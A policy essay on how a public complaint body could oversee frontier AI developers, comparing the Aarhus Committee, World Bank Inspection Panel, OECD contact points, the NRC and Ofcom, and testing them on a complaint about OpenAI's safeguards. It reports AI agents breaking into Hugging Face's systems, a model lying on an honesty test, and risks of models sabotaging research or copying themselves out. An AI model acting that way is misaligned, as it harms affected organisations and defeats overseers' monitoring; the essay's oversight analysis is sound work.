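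The Aarhus Committee excludes some official complainants. It rejected a complaint filed partly by the environmental attorney-general of Upper Austria because that office is an organ of the state, but it accepted one from a Scottish community council, whose members are volunteers without regulatory powers. A body for frontier AI would need a similar rule if it wanted to prevent governments from using complaints against foreign developers.

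### Sincere complaints to the wrong body

Many of the complaints that the Aarhus Committee rejected came from people who misunderstood its role. Some had lost an environmental case in a national court and wanted the Committee to reverse the result. The Committee can examine whether people had access to a court, but it does not hear appeals. After rejecting a complaint of this kind from Kazakhstan, it decided to add examples of inadmissible cases to its information sheet. It has also rejected a complaint about a draft British policy, and one about Albania that repeated issues it had already considered.

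The same confusion is likely with AI. A researcher who reports a skipped safety test through the EU AI Office's general complaints tool has used the wrong channel. Treating that complaint as abuse would be unfair, since even lawyers find it hard to distinguish AI models from AI systems. Clear instructions and a duty to forward misdirected complaints would help more than a penalty.

Chatbots may be adding to complaint overload. The European Ombudsman (2026), who investigates complaints about EU institutions, handled 3,490 complaints in 2025, up 54% from 2,264 the year before. The office believes this was partly because AI tools recommended it to people looking for help with the EU administration. It has since set up an AI taskforce and taken steps to reduce complaints outside its mandate.

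Over the same period, the European Ombudsman's inquiries rose by only 19%, from 415 to 492. That is about one extra inquiry for every 16 extra complaints, compared with one inquiry for every five or six complaints in 2024. Many of the new complaints were probably misdirected or weak, although a staff shortage could also have limited the number of inquiries.

### Why individuals filed so many complaints in 2025

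The number of complaints to National Contact Points more than doubled in 2025, almost entirely because individuals filed more. The OECD suggests that the contact points' efforts to promote themselves in recent years may partly explain the increase. This is plausible because the complaints were unusually widespread, with 32 contact points receiving at least one, compared with 17 the year before. A single campaign would be more likely to target a few countries, though five contact points still received just over half of the complaints.

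Promotion alone doesn't seem enough to explain such a sudden change. Contact points organised slightly fewer events in 2025 than in 2024, and took part in fewer events organised by others than in any of the previous eight years. Consumer problems may have contributed. The share of complaints that cited the Guidelines' chapter on consumers was double its historical average, and individuals filed 74% of those complaints. But the OECD says individuals generally raised similar issues to other complainants, and about similar industries.

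The OECD does not attribute the surge to AI. The timing is consistent with that explanation, since the European Ombudsman saw a steep rise in the same year, but nobody appears to have checked how many of the complaints to contact points were written with a chatbot or filed on its advice.

### Complaints written with AI

Financial ombudsmen have more direct experience of complaints written with AI. The Australian Financial Complaints Authority received more than 30,000 complaints in the first quarter of 2026, up 23% from a year earlier, and warned that AI-generated material was clogging its systems, according to Capital Brief's *AI slop is clogging up Australia’s financial complaints system*. Some of the increase may come from worse conduct by financial firms, so the 23% does not measure AI's effect.

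Which?'s *Bank complaint delays warning as AI 'makes up fake laws'* reports that Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service sees AI-written complaints as an "emerging risk" but not yet a major operational problem. Invented laws are a bigger problem than added length, because a caseworker has to look up each citation to find out that it is false. A complaint about an AI developer could similarly cite a commitment the developer never made, or quote a version of its safety framework that does not exist.

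AI tools also help people who would otherwise struggle to complain. Ombudsman Western Australia's *AI in complaints* (2026) tells public agencies that the tools can help vulnerable people put a complaint into words and make it easier for the agency to understand. It lists signs of AI writing, such as very formal language, a rigid structure and long sentences. A complaint drafted by a cautious lawyer has the same features, so rejecting complaints that look AI-written would exclude some of the best-prepared ones.

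Organisations mostly respond to AI-assisted complaints by controlling length. In London, Barnet Council's *Using AI to help you with your complaint* warns residents that the council may ask for a shorter, clearer version before it begins, and that AI-assisted complaints may take longer. *Addressing the challenge of AI-generated complaints*, by the law firm CMS, advises that organisations often do not have to answer every point and should concentrate on the main issues. The Aarhus Committee has also long taken the view that it does not have to address every argument, and its 2011 decision on disorganised material would apply equally well to material written by a chatbot.

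These measures would not have prevented the Aarhus Committee's overload, which probably comes more from following up old findings than from new complaints. The European Environmental Bureau's *Aarhus Convention* (2026) says the Committee is now handling a record number of cases, and that most governments at a meeting this summer still did not offer to pay what they owe. The Bureau is a network of environmental NGOs that want the Committee to survive, but the EU has also acknowledged the heavy caseload. In the Council of the European Union's *Aarhus Convention and PRTR Protocol* (2021), the EU supported prioritizing cases about systemic problems. This would save time, but a person with a strong complaint about a single decision might wait even longer.

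### Reprisals against complainants

The Aarhus Convention requires governments to ensure that nobody is "penalized, persecuted or harassed" for using their rights under it. In the worst known breach involving a complainant, Belarus in 2021 dissolved Ecohome, an environmental NGO that had been taking part in the Convention's Compliance Committee's review of the country. The Committee said this was the first time in the Convention's history that a government had silenced an NGO in this way. It invited Ecohome's former representatives to continue in the organisation's place, so that the dissolution would not end the case.

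The EU supported suspending Belarus's rights under the Convention unless it reversed the decision by December 2021. Belarus did not, and withdrew from the Convention the following year. The strongest sanction available therefore did not help Ecohome, and Belarusians lost the right to bring new complaints. A voluntary complaint scheme for AI developers would have the same weakness, because a developer that faced a serious penalty for retaliating could leave the scheme.

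In October 2021 governments also created the post of Special Rapporteur on Environmental Defenders, to respond faster than the Committee can. Michel Forst, a former UN rapporteur on human rights defenders, has held it since June 2022. People can write to Forst without a lawyer and without first going to court. He can contact the government within days, make the case public, or issue a protection measure that requires the government to stop the harassment.

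Forst had received more than 115 complaints from 23 countries by September 2026 (Coiley, 2026, *Who Protects Environmental Defenders?*), up from 95 a year earlier (Business and Human Rights Centre, *UN Special Rapporteur documents complaints and regional threats against environmental defenders*). He receives about 27 complaints a year, roughly three times as many as the Committee receives from the public. Many of them concern protesters rather than people who had complained to the Committee, so the figures don't show how risky it is to file a complaint.

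Forst's first referral to the Committee, for example, is about the UK's treatment of climate protesters. No5 reports that one protester, a member of Just Stop Oil, spent 113 days in custody on remand and then faced harsh bail conditions. A court later sentenced him to four years in prison over a plan to protest on the M25 motorway. Governments disagree about how far the Convention should protect protesters. According to Barritt and Leino-Sandberg, the EU wanted to replace a reference to protecting peaceful protesters from "any use of force" with language about reasonable and proportionate force at the 2025 Meeting of the Parties.

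Complaining about a development bank can be dangerous because the borrowing government controls the police. In September 2012, people from the Gambella region of Ethiopia complained to the Inspection Panel about a World Bank programme for basic services. Omot Agwa, a pastor, interpreted for the Panel when it visited the region. The Ethiopian authorities arrested him in March 2015 and later charged him under an anti-terrorism law. The Panel can keep complainants' names confidential, but this does not protect an interpreter whom officials have seen travelling with its staff.

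The Business and Human Rights Centre also recorded 790 attacks across 80 countries in 2025 on people who had raised concerns about businesses (humanrightsdefenders.blog, 2026). This count includes attacks on protesters and community leaders as well as complainants. Forst told Coiley that companies increasingly use strategic lawsuits to silence environmental defenders. A company can exhaust a small group's money and time with such a lawsuit even if it expects to lose.

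Critics of AI developers have already faced legal demands. In 2025, while defending itself against Elon Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI sent subpoenas to several nonprofits that had criticised its restructuring, including Encode and the Midas Project. Nathan Calvin of Encode said that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena for his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that several groups had campaigned in support of Musk's opposition to the restructuring, and that this raised questions about who was funding them. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's request to block the restructuring.

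A company may legitimately ask whether its opponent in court is funding its critics. But a demand for a campaigner's messages with legislators goes well beyond funding, and a small nonprofit has to pay lawyers to contest it. SB 53 had not yet taken effect, so the subpoenas were not a response to a complaint under it. The Midas Project still accused OpenAI of breaking that law a few months after the subpoenas, but a less determined group might have stayed quiet.

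An AI developer can also retaliate without going to court. It could close the account of a researcher who depends on access to its models, or stop hiring a contractor who tests them. SB 53's protections for employees who report violations do not cover contractors, so the contractor might have no remedy.

### What each filter would keep out

All three long-running mechanisms refuse anonymous complaints. Knowing who complained lets the reviewer ask questions and judge whether the complainant has been reliable before, and it makes it harder for one person to pose as many. But requiring a name also discourages complaints from contractors and from companies that depend on a developer's model. The Inspection Panel and the contact points reduce this problem by offering confidentiality on request, but that works less well when only a few people could have known the facts in the complaint.

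Even a procedure designed to protect people from reprisals needs some personal details. UNECE's *Format for complaints to the Aarhus Convention’s Special Rapporteur on Environmental Defenders* (2022) asks for each victim's full name, date of birth and address, and warns that the Rapporteur may be unable to act if he cannot contact the victims or a representative. A victim in hiding could therefore be contacted through a representative.

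A minimum standard of evidence is the best protection against AI-written complaints, because a chatbot can produce fluent allegations far more easily than genuine documents. The Aarhus Committee asks for corroborating information and sometimes gives complainants a chance to supply more before it rejects them. However, such a standard can also exclude people who have a good reason for saying little. In 2010 a British complainant told the Committee that answering its questions fully might damage her case in a national court. She asked for three more months, or for her answers to stay confidential until then. The Committee closed the file because she could not provide the information.

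In frontier AI, a reviewer that demanded proof of a skipped safety test would get complaints almost only from insiders. It would be fairer to ask for evidence an outsider could reasonably have, such as the text of the developer's commitment and the gap in its published results.

Another option is to accept complaints only from designated organisations, such as approved NGOs and trade unions. The OECD's figures for 2025 give a rough idea of the effect. Individuals brought nearly two-thirds of the cases that contact points rejected, but also more than a third of those they accepted. Limiting complaints to organisations would therefore have saved much of the work of rejecting weak cases, but it would also have excluded many that deserved a closer look. Some of those individuals might have found an NGO to file for them, though NGOs have limited staff and their own priorities.

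Designation also gives power to whoever draws up the list. A government that wanted to protect its leading AI developer could leave that developer's most persistent critics off the list, and Belarus went further by dissolving a critic.

Fees would do the most harm for the least benefit. A $100 charge might deter someone who had asked a chatbot to write ten complaints, but it might also deter a student, a driver who had lost access to an app, or a small charity. It would not deter a rival developer, which could spend far more than that on an hour of a lawyer's time. The body could refund the fee for accepted complaints, but people without much money would still have to risk it, and those with the least experience of complaining would be the most likely to lose it.

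## One complaint tested against each set of rules

In February 2026 the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had deployed GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required for a model rated High for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI answered that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex could not.

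Suppose that on 10 February, the day Nolan reported this allegation, the Midas Project had filed it with every body described so far. The OECD's contact points, the European Commission and California can already examine OpenAI. The Aarhus committee and the Inspection Panel cannot, so this test applies their rules as if OpenAI were the state or the World Bank, respectively, and changes nothing else.

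| | Aarhus committee | Inspection Panel | OECD contact point | European Commission | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May the Midas Project file? | Yes | Only for two or more affected people | Yes | No, but it can send a letter | Not through the incident portal, but it can write to the Attorney General |
| Must it show harm? | No | Yes, actual or likely | No, a neglected risk is enough | No | For most incident reports, but not for a framework violation |
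| What text applies? | A treaty | The organisation's own policies | The OECD Guidelines | The AI Act | The developer's own framework |
| Can the reviewer get internal evidence? | Only with consent | Yes, records and staff | Only with consent | Yes, on pain of fines | Yes, by subpoena |
| Who decides the remedy? | The parties to the treaty | Management proposes, the board approves | The company | The Commission | A court, if the Attorney General sues |
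| How long does it take? | Two to eight years in past cases, then a vote | About 13 months if everyone meets the targets | 883 days on average | No deadline | No deadline, and no public answer after almost ten months |
| Where does the complaint fail? | Evidence and remedy | Harm | Evidence and remedy | Filing | No right to an answer |

The two bodies that would accept the complaint cannot compel evidence, while the three that can get the evidence would either turn the Midas Project away or owe it no answer. One possible reason is that governments risk less by letting anyone complain to a body that can only ask questions and make recommendations. But a law can combine open complaints with stronger powers, as EU privacy law does by letting individuals complain to authorities that can investigate and fine.

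### Nobody had been hurt yet

The Inspection Panel would reject the complaint for lack of harm. At least two people would have to show that OpenAI's breach had directly affected them or was likely to. The Panel's list of harms from past cases includes lost land, polluted water, damaged sacred places and gender-based violence. Most of these happen to particular people in a particular place.

A model that might deceive its developer doesn't threaten any particular person. In its system card, OpenAI accepted that a model with strong hacking skills could plausibly sabotage research or copy itself out of the company if it also had long-range autonomy and a tendency to do such things. The company said it had no evidence of such autonomy or tendency in GPT-5.3-Codex. To show that harm was likely, complainants would have to prove that the model had both, mostly with evidence that only OpenAI holds.

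The World Bank resolution also requires the harm to be a material deterioration in people's situation. Someone who faces a slightly higher chance of a catastrophe has not yet lost anything the Panel could measure.

Hugging Face could have shown harm after July, when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. But the models that carried out that attack were not the ones in the complaint, and the Panel considers only harm that results from the breach alleged in the complaint. A new complaint about those models might succeed, but it would come after the kind of event that misalignment safeguards are meant to prevent.

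The only way around the harm test is a request from the World Bank's Board or a Board member. The equivalent at OpenAI would be a director asking for a review, so the Midas Project would have to persuade someone on the board of the company it was accusing.

The Aarhus committee would ask for corroborating information, and the Midas Project could send the framework and the system card. It would not ask about harm. It would also consider whether the group had tried a domestic remedy first. Only the Attorney General can sue under SB 53, so the group had no obvious court to try, and the complaint would probably be admissible. A contact point would probably accept it too, because due diligence covers harm that a company might cause.

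None of the European Commission's three channels would accept this complaint from an outside watchdog. A letter sent in February would also have arrived almost six months before the Commission gained its enforcement powers over models. In California, the Attorney General could sue over a framework violation that harmed no one, but the Midas Project cannot force him to decide whether to sue.

### Whose rules apply

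California and the Inspection Panel both judge an organisation against the wording of its own policies. This helps the Midas Project's complaint, because OpenAI's table of safeguards, read literally, supports it.

A contact point would ask whether a responsible company would have used this model widely inside its own systems with monitoring that was not in real time, so it would not have to interpret the table. OpenAI could no longer rely on ambiguous drafting, but it could cite its system card, according to which the monitoring covered all internal use of its coding models through standard tools and suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex had a low propensity for misalignment. A contact point might accept that OpenAI had acted reasonably.

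An outside standard can also require developers to follow their own frameworks. Developers promised this at the Seoul summit, and The Midas Project notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI imposes similar obligations on the companies that sign it. If a treaty on frontier AI included this promise, a body like the Aarhus committee could rule on the disputed wording.

The choice of text would matter more in a complaint against Anthropic, which wrote a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy SB 53. According to the Midas Project, the framework defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. A complaint that Anthropic had skipped a safeguard in its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy could therefore fail in California at this step, even if the evidence were strong.

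Clearer wording would not remove the other obstacles. In August 2025 xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time, and argued that the threshold did not apply to a coding model. Any reviewer could compare that figure with the threshold, but the Inspection Panel would still have asked who had been harmed, and SB 53 had not yet taken effect.

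### What only OpenAI knew

Outsiders can use public documents to determine what the framework required, but they would need other evidence to judge whether OpenAI's internal experts were right that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy.

Such judgements are worth checking because developers can be under pressure to reach them. The Midas Project quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, as saying that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Concluding that the systems had those capabilities could have forced Anthropic into a costly slowdown. Karnofsky does not believe this pressure led the company to make unreasonable decisions. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI's experts resisted similar pressure unless someone independent reads the test results and questions the staff.

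The Inspection Panel could do both. The Commission and California could demand the documents, and California may already have a relevant one. The safeguards in dispute were for internal use, and California requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use, by default every three months. But these summaries are exempt from public records requests, so the Midas Project cannot use them to find out how OpenAI assessed the risk.

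The Aarhus committee and a contact point would have to ask OpenAI for its evidence. If OpenAI refused, they could criticise the refusal but would have little basis for rejecting its conclusion about autonomy.

Neither body could impose a remedy if it found against OpenAI. A contact point could only recommend one. Under the Aarhus model, other developers would vote on whether to endorse the finding, and they might be lenient because they could soon face a complaint themselves. Before the 2025 Meeting of the Parties, for example, the Council of the EU set out a proposal to postpone the decision on Poland, an EU member state.

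### A decision in July 2028

If the contact point took the average 883 days, it would decide the complaint of 10 February 2026 on 12 July 2028. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, about 20 months before that date. On 1 April 2027, it plans to withdraw GPT-5.3-Codex from its API, the service that lets other companies' software use its models. Most customers would therefore lose access to the model more than 15 months before the decision.

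A contested case may run past July 2028. The OECD describes four cases that ended in a finding against an organisation, and three of them took longer than the 29-month average. The contact points took about 27 months over Shein, 34 over Bonsucro, 49 over Uber and 52 over Telenor. Two cases that ended in 2025 took more than 66 months, and at that pace the Midas Project would wait until at least August 2031. If its case took the 12 to 14 months the OECD recommends, it would end between February and April 2027.

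The Inspection Panel would be faster if the complaint passed the harm test and everyone met the targets. The Board would approve an investigation in mid-May 2026, and the two sides would have until about the end of June to decide on mediation. If they declined mediation, the Panel would publish its investigation plan in August and finish its report in February 2027. Management would propose its remedy in late March, days before the model's withdrawal. Mediation could delay these later steps by up to 18 months.

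The Aarhus committee's timing is harder to predict. It took just under 23 months to report on a complaint from a Lithuanian community association (Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee, 2008). At that speed, the Midas Project would have findings around January 2028, and the parties could vote on them in 2029. If the case took eight years, as the Friends of the Earth complaint about the UK did, the findings would come in 2034 and the next regular vote in 2037.

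Some disputes over safety frameworks last only days, while the Inspection Panel allows itself 15 business days to decide whether to register a complaint. On 12 February 2026, for example, Google released an improved version of Gemini 3's Deep Think mode. The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, and Google replied that its evaluations of the older Gemini 3 Pro applied. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate safety document. The group took this as a sign that Deep Think had been running on the new model.

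No finding would have come before the attack on Hugging Face in July under any of these timetables. But OpenAI would have had to explain itself sooner under the Panel's procedure. It would have had to respond with evidence by about 1 April and publish that response within three days of the Board's decision in mid-May, so outsiders could have read its reasoning about autonomy roughly two months before the attack.

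OpenAI's February reasoning would have been useful in July. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Nolan that the model involved appeared to meet OpenAI's definition of Critical cybersecurity capability, the level above High. At that level, Calvin said, the framework requires safeguards before development can continue. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project also thought that, on a plain reading, the models met the definition, partly because they had operated independently for so long. With the February reasoning, Calvin and Johnston could have asked which of OpenAI's tests had missed this ability, or what had changed since.

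### Which findings would still be useful

By July 2028, a recommendation to add safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex would be almost useless. A finding that its monitoring was too slow would mostly be of historical interest, because OpenAI has since introduced monitoring that can interrupt risky activity. A ruling on the disputed wording might also be out of date, because OpenAI said in the system card that future versions of the framework would state its intended meaning more explicitly. After that change, the ruling would apply only to past conduct.

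A ruling on how to handle uncertainty would stay relevant for longer. When uncertain, OpenAI had made the cautious assumption about cybersecurity but not about autonomy, and developers will face the same choice whenever a model's abilities improve faster than the tests for them. A contact point could decide in 2028 that due diligence requires the cautious assumption in both cases, and complainants could cite that decision in complaints about later models.

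It would also be useful to know whether a developer may explain what its framework "meant" in the same document that announces a release, since any developer with an ambiguous rule could try this. A reviewer might decide that a developer can clarify a rule for future models but must apply the published wording to the current one.

A late finding could also establish responsibility for past conduct. If OpenAI had made a misleading statement about its compliance, the statement would still be misleading after OpenAI withdrew the model. Some of the evidence should survive, because SB 53 requires a developer that redacts a published safety document to keep the unredacted information for five years, or until early 2031 for a document from February 2026. But the law does not expressly require developers to keep every test log or internal message, and staff who remember the decision may have left.

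The older mechanisms show the same difference between one-off decisions and lasting practices. The Norwegian contact point criticised Telenor's conduct long after the company had decided to sell its Myanmar business, but Uber's way of deactivating drivers was a continuing practice that it could still change. The UK's caps on legal costs have barely changed in a decade, so even a very late finding about them applies to the current rules.

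### Why some complaints changed conduct and others did not

The rules in the table cannot explain all the differences in results, because complaints under the same rules have ended very differently. The Aarhus committee applied the same tests to the EU and the UK. *Balancing EU Autonomy and International Obligations* describes how the EU changed its law. The UK, for which complying would cost more, has not resolved the problem of legal costs.

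Better access to evidence does not guarantee a remedy either. Investigators found breaches in both the Uganda road case and the Mundra power plant case, but only the first led to much change.

In the successful cases, refusing to act would probably have harmed the organisation more than acting, as when OpenAI needed the Attorney General's approval to restructure. This helps explain why the Midas Project's complaint had so little effect. OpenAI had already released the model, the maximum penalty was $1 million per violation, and no regulator was withholding an approval it needed. Adding the safeguards might have slowed its own engineers. Of the five bodies in the table, only the Commission could have changed OpenAI's incentives quickly, by keeping a model off the market, but it did not yet have that power.

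A few institutions are not enough to show that this explanation is correct. The EU had an easy way to comply, a deadline and pressure from its own member states at the same time, so it is unclear which mattered most. The cases also aren't a random sample. IPS counts 186 complaints to the Inspection Panel, and the Uganda road is well known partly because the Panel's supporters cite it as a success. None of the organisations that changed their conduct after a formal complaint to these bodies was a frontier AI developer.

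Only four of the contact points' follow-ups in 2025 reached a clear result, which is too few to estimate a success rate. The company had complied fully in two of them and not at all in the other two. Even if these four were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of companies that comply fully would run from about 7% to 93%.

A single case can disprove a general claim. The EU's 2021 reform shows that a law can change in response to a finding that no one has yet endorsed, and Mundra shows that an independent finding of a breach does not guarantee compensation. To learn how often complaints work, someone would have to check what happened after every finding, and the contact points do not always do this, even when they have planned to.

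## How a complaint body for frontier AI could be designed

Two groups of researchers have already worked out how independent reviewers could examine frontier AI developers. In doing so, they answered many of the questions a complaint body would face, but neither group's proposal includes public complaints among the events that start a review.

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers voluntarily hire an outside firm to check whether they follow their own frameworks. It covers six questions: who conducts the review, what information the reviewer sees, how the reviewer measures compliance, what outsiders learn, whether a developer that fails must delay anything, and when reviews take place.

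Homewood and colleagues suggest three levels of ambition for reviews. In the minimalist version, a large accounting firm reads organisation charts, board minutes and public documents whenever the developer invites it, and the developer announces only that a review took place. The more ambitious version adds an AI evaluation firm, internal process documents, staff interviews and a yearly schedule, and the developer publishes the overall result. In the comprehensive version, reviewers also see system logs and test results, and the developer publishes a summary report. They think leading developers could already manage the first two.

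At every level, the developer commissions the review, but it can agree in advance that certain events, such as a major incident, will trigger one. The simplest way to give outsiders a role would be to make an admissible complaint one of those events.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes deeper audits of a whole company and defines four levels of assurance. Level 1 is the best of current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At level 2, the near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more confidential information and assess risks across the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, but level 4 would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company. A reviewer would probably need a level 2 audit to resolve the Midas Project's complaint, because OpenAI's defence depended on the judgement of its own experts.

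Brundage and colleagues name new releases and serious incidents as reasons for an extra review. They also want each audit to list its assumptions and to lapse when those assumptions fail. People could use complaints to report such failures to the auditor. For example, if an auditor had approved a company's monitoring on the assumption that it covered all internal use, an outsider with evidence of a gap could ask the auditor to look again.

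### Who may complain when everyone is at risk

When a risk falls on everybody, a rule that only affected people may complain excludes either no one or everyone.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) avoids this problem by letting any person ask it to modify, suspend or revoke a nuclear licence, under rule 10 CFR 2.206. Petitioners don't have to prove that they live close enough to a plant to be in danger. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's 10 CFR 2.206 Petition Review Process* (2017) counted 38 petitions in financial years 2013 to 2016, just under ten a year. Opening the process to everyone did not overwhelm the agency, though this was before chatbots could write petitions. In July 2025 NRC's *2.206 Petition Documents* listed only two petitions under consideration, both from campaign groups.

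The UK has chosen a narrower rule for online safety. Since January 2026, certain organisations have been able to bring a "super-complaint" to Ofcom, the communications regulator, about online services that create a material risk of significant harm, even if nobody has been hurt yet. *Online safety super-complaints* (2026) says Ofcom will check an organisation's eligibility within 30 days and usually respond to an admissible complaint within 90 days. Individuals can report problems, but Ofcom cannot investigate their complaints.

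The UK Government's *Online Safety Super-Complaints (Eligibility and Procedural Matters) Regulations 2025* (2025) require the complainant to be a body that represents users or the public, is independent of the services that Ofcom regulates, contributes regularly to public debate as an expert, and is likely to follow Ofcom's guidance. Such a specialist body can combine evidence from many people, which saves the regulator from sorting it.

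Nobody seems to have used the right so far. Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026) confirms that it had received no super-complaints by 16 July. That covers only six months, and Ofcom did not publish its final guidance until February. But several groups had warned that the criteria were too strict. Ofcom's *Guidance on super-complaints under the Online Safety Act 2023* (2026) records that Reset Tech, an NGO, feared they would exclude groups that had worked with online platforms. The consumer group Which? pointed out that a charity for older people might notice a harm without having published anything about online safety.

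Ofcom says complainants must meet every eligibility criterion, but money from a regulated company does not automatically disqualify an organisation, and only the lead organisation in a joint complaint has to be eligible. A body for frontier AI would need at least this much flexibility, because many of the people who could recognise a skipped evaluation have worked with developers.

A complaint body for frontier AI should not copy the British rule that a complaint about a single company must be of particular importance or affect a particularly large number of people. Almost every complaint about a safety framework concerns one company. A skipped test for biological weapons risks would presumably be important enough, but a late Risk Report might not be.

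Ofcom can also reject a super-complaint if a court or another regulator is considering any part of the matter. Which? feared that Ofcom would turn away important complaints because of a tangential overlap. NRC staff can also reject a petition when a "proceeding" is under way, and the Inspector General found no clear definition of that word. OpenAI already faces lawsuits from California, Florida and other states, so a broad version of this rule could block most complaints about its safety practices for years. A complaint body should decline a case only if a court is likely to answer the same question.

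An open complaint process seems better than a list of approved organisations, provided that complainants identify a commitment and cite public evidence that the developer breached it. Organisations with a good record could get a faster decision, as they do at Ofcom, which can recheck an organisation's eligibility in 15 days instead of 30.

### What to measure against when the framework changes

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists several changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy since the previous report, including new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning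 threshold. If someone complained about this, the reviewer would first have to establish which threshold applied on which day.

The fairest starting point is to judge a company by the commitments in force when it acted, because it could know what they required. But the company could weaken a commitment the day before a release, and SB 53 allows this by letting the developer publish the change afterwards. A better rule would make developers announce a weaker commitment 30 days before relying on it. The reviewer should be able to grant exceptions, since a company that discovered one of its tests was useless would otherwise have to keep running it for another month.

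The alternative is to measure every developer against the same outside standard, which no company could weaken on its own, but somebody would have to write that standard and keep it up to date. The reviewer would also have to judge whether a company's safeguards were good enough, which Homewood and colleagues call an adequacy review and distinguish from checking compliance.

The main argument for an outside standard is that without one, complaints could encourage developers to write vaguer commitments. Homewood and colleagues quote a line from Anthropic's policy that it "may also solicit external expert input", which the company could hardly break. They would prefer a commitment that specifies when Anthropic must consult experts.

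Another suggestion is to turn each broad commitment into a list of yes-or-no checks. If a developer promises to keep its safety case (the argument that a model is safe) accurate after release, the reviewer could check whether two named employees are monitoring it and whether the company reviews the threats every quarter. These checks would make existing promises easier to assess, but the company would have to agree to the list or a law would have to require one.

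A reviewer could also publish a finding that a commitment is too vague to check. This would at least stop a company with vague commitments from looking better than one with precise commitments that it occasionally fails to meet. But many companies would rather have a promise called vague than be found to have broken it. The objection therefore seems right about any body that can enforce only what companies choose to promise. Fully answering it would require a law that sets minimum commitments, and SB 53 does not set them.

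### Who reviews and who pays

Large accounting firms know how to check compliance and protect secrets but know little about frontier AI. Evaluation groups such as METR understand the models but had no experience of compliance reviews as of 2025, when Homewood and colleagues compared the options and suggested combining the two. This solves the problem of expertise, but the developer still chooses and pays the reviewers, who may be lenient to keep a large client.

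In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators continuous, "employee-like access" so that they could verify the company's safety practices and commitments. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check, because it is too small and too close to Anthropic, and because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

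Gyges's best point is the one about revocation, because it would apply even to a perfectly independent reviewer. A bank, by contrast, cannot dismiss its supervisor. But a reviewer without legal authority can still publish unwelcome conclusions, as METR has about Anthropic.

A levy would give developers less influence over their reviewers. Each large developer would pay into a common fund, and the complaint body would choose the reviewer for each case. Brundage and colleagues want researchers to explore payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. They also want auditors to disclose financial ties and observe cooling-off periods when they move to or from industry. However, a levy would probably need a law, and it would not enlarge the small group of people who understand frontier models, who would still mostly know each other.

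A government regulator could review complaints itself, using powers it already has, but it might not be impartial about its own decisions. People who had petitioned the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, told its Inspector General that the agency could not be objective when the staff who had made a decision also reviewed petitions against it. An AI regulator that had tested a model before its release would have the same conflict of interest, so complaints about that model should go to people who did not test it.

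### Access to confidential and dangerous information

METR's reviews of Anthropic are the best evidence on what a reviewer gains from seeing confidential documents. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assessed the company's claim that catastrophic harm from misaligned models was unlikely, based solely on the internal version of the August report. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities, not because its safeguards were strong.

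Jurkovic and colleagues came to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested because they saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of the report. Anyone who relied on the published report would have had too favourable a view of the monitoring, and so less reason to complain. This supports giving reviewers confidential documents, but also shows that complainants will miss some of the problems most worth reporting.

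METR later had much wider access when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. The wider access improved METR's understanding, but readers could not check its reasoning.

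Sharing secrets with reviewers can also make a company less secure. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, an insider from Amazon Web Services noticed a misconfiguration during a compliance review and later exploited it to access data from the bank Capital One. A leak of model weights could do far more damage. A developer can reduce the risk by having reviewers read documents on its premises, logging every file they open, and limiting each reviewer's access to what their task requires.

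A complaint can further limit the exposure of sensitive information, because reviewers need only the evidence that bears on the allegation. For a complaint about monitoring, they might need logs and staff interviews, but not the model's weights. Reviewers could start with the least sensitive records and ask for more only if those did not settle the question.

A rival or a foreign government might file a complaint to obtain sensitive evidence. The complainant should therefore receive the finding and the reasons, but not the underlying records. For tests related to biological weapons, a small team with security clearance could read the results on site. The team would report only whether the developer had run the test and applied its own threshold correctly.

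### Interim measures before a release

The strongest argument for letting a reviewer pause a release before deciding a complaint is that developers can't recall model weights once they are published. Homewood and colleagues discuss delays only for cases where a reviewer has already found that a company failed to comply, which would often be too late. Nuclear petitioners, by contrast, can ask the NRC for immediate action.

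If a complaint automatically paused a launch, a competitor could file one just beforehand and gain a week or two in the market, even if the reviewer then dismissed it. The reviewer should therefore decide whether to order a pause, and should require specific evidence of a breach that could lead to severe and irreversible harm. Limiting the pause to 14 days would give the reviewer time to check whether the developer had run a required test, but not to investigate a complicated dispute.

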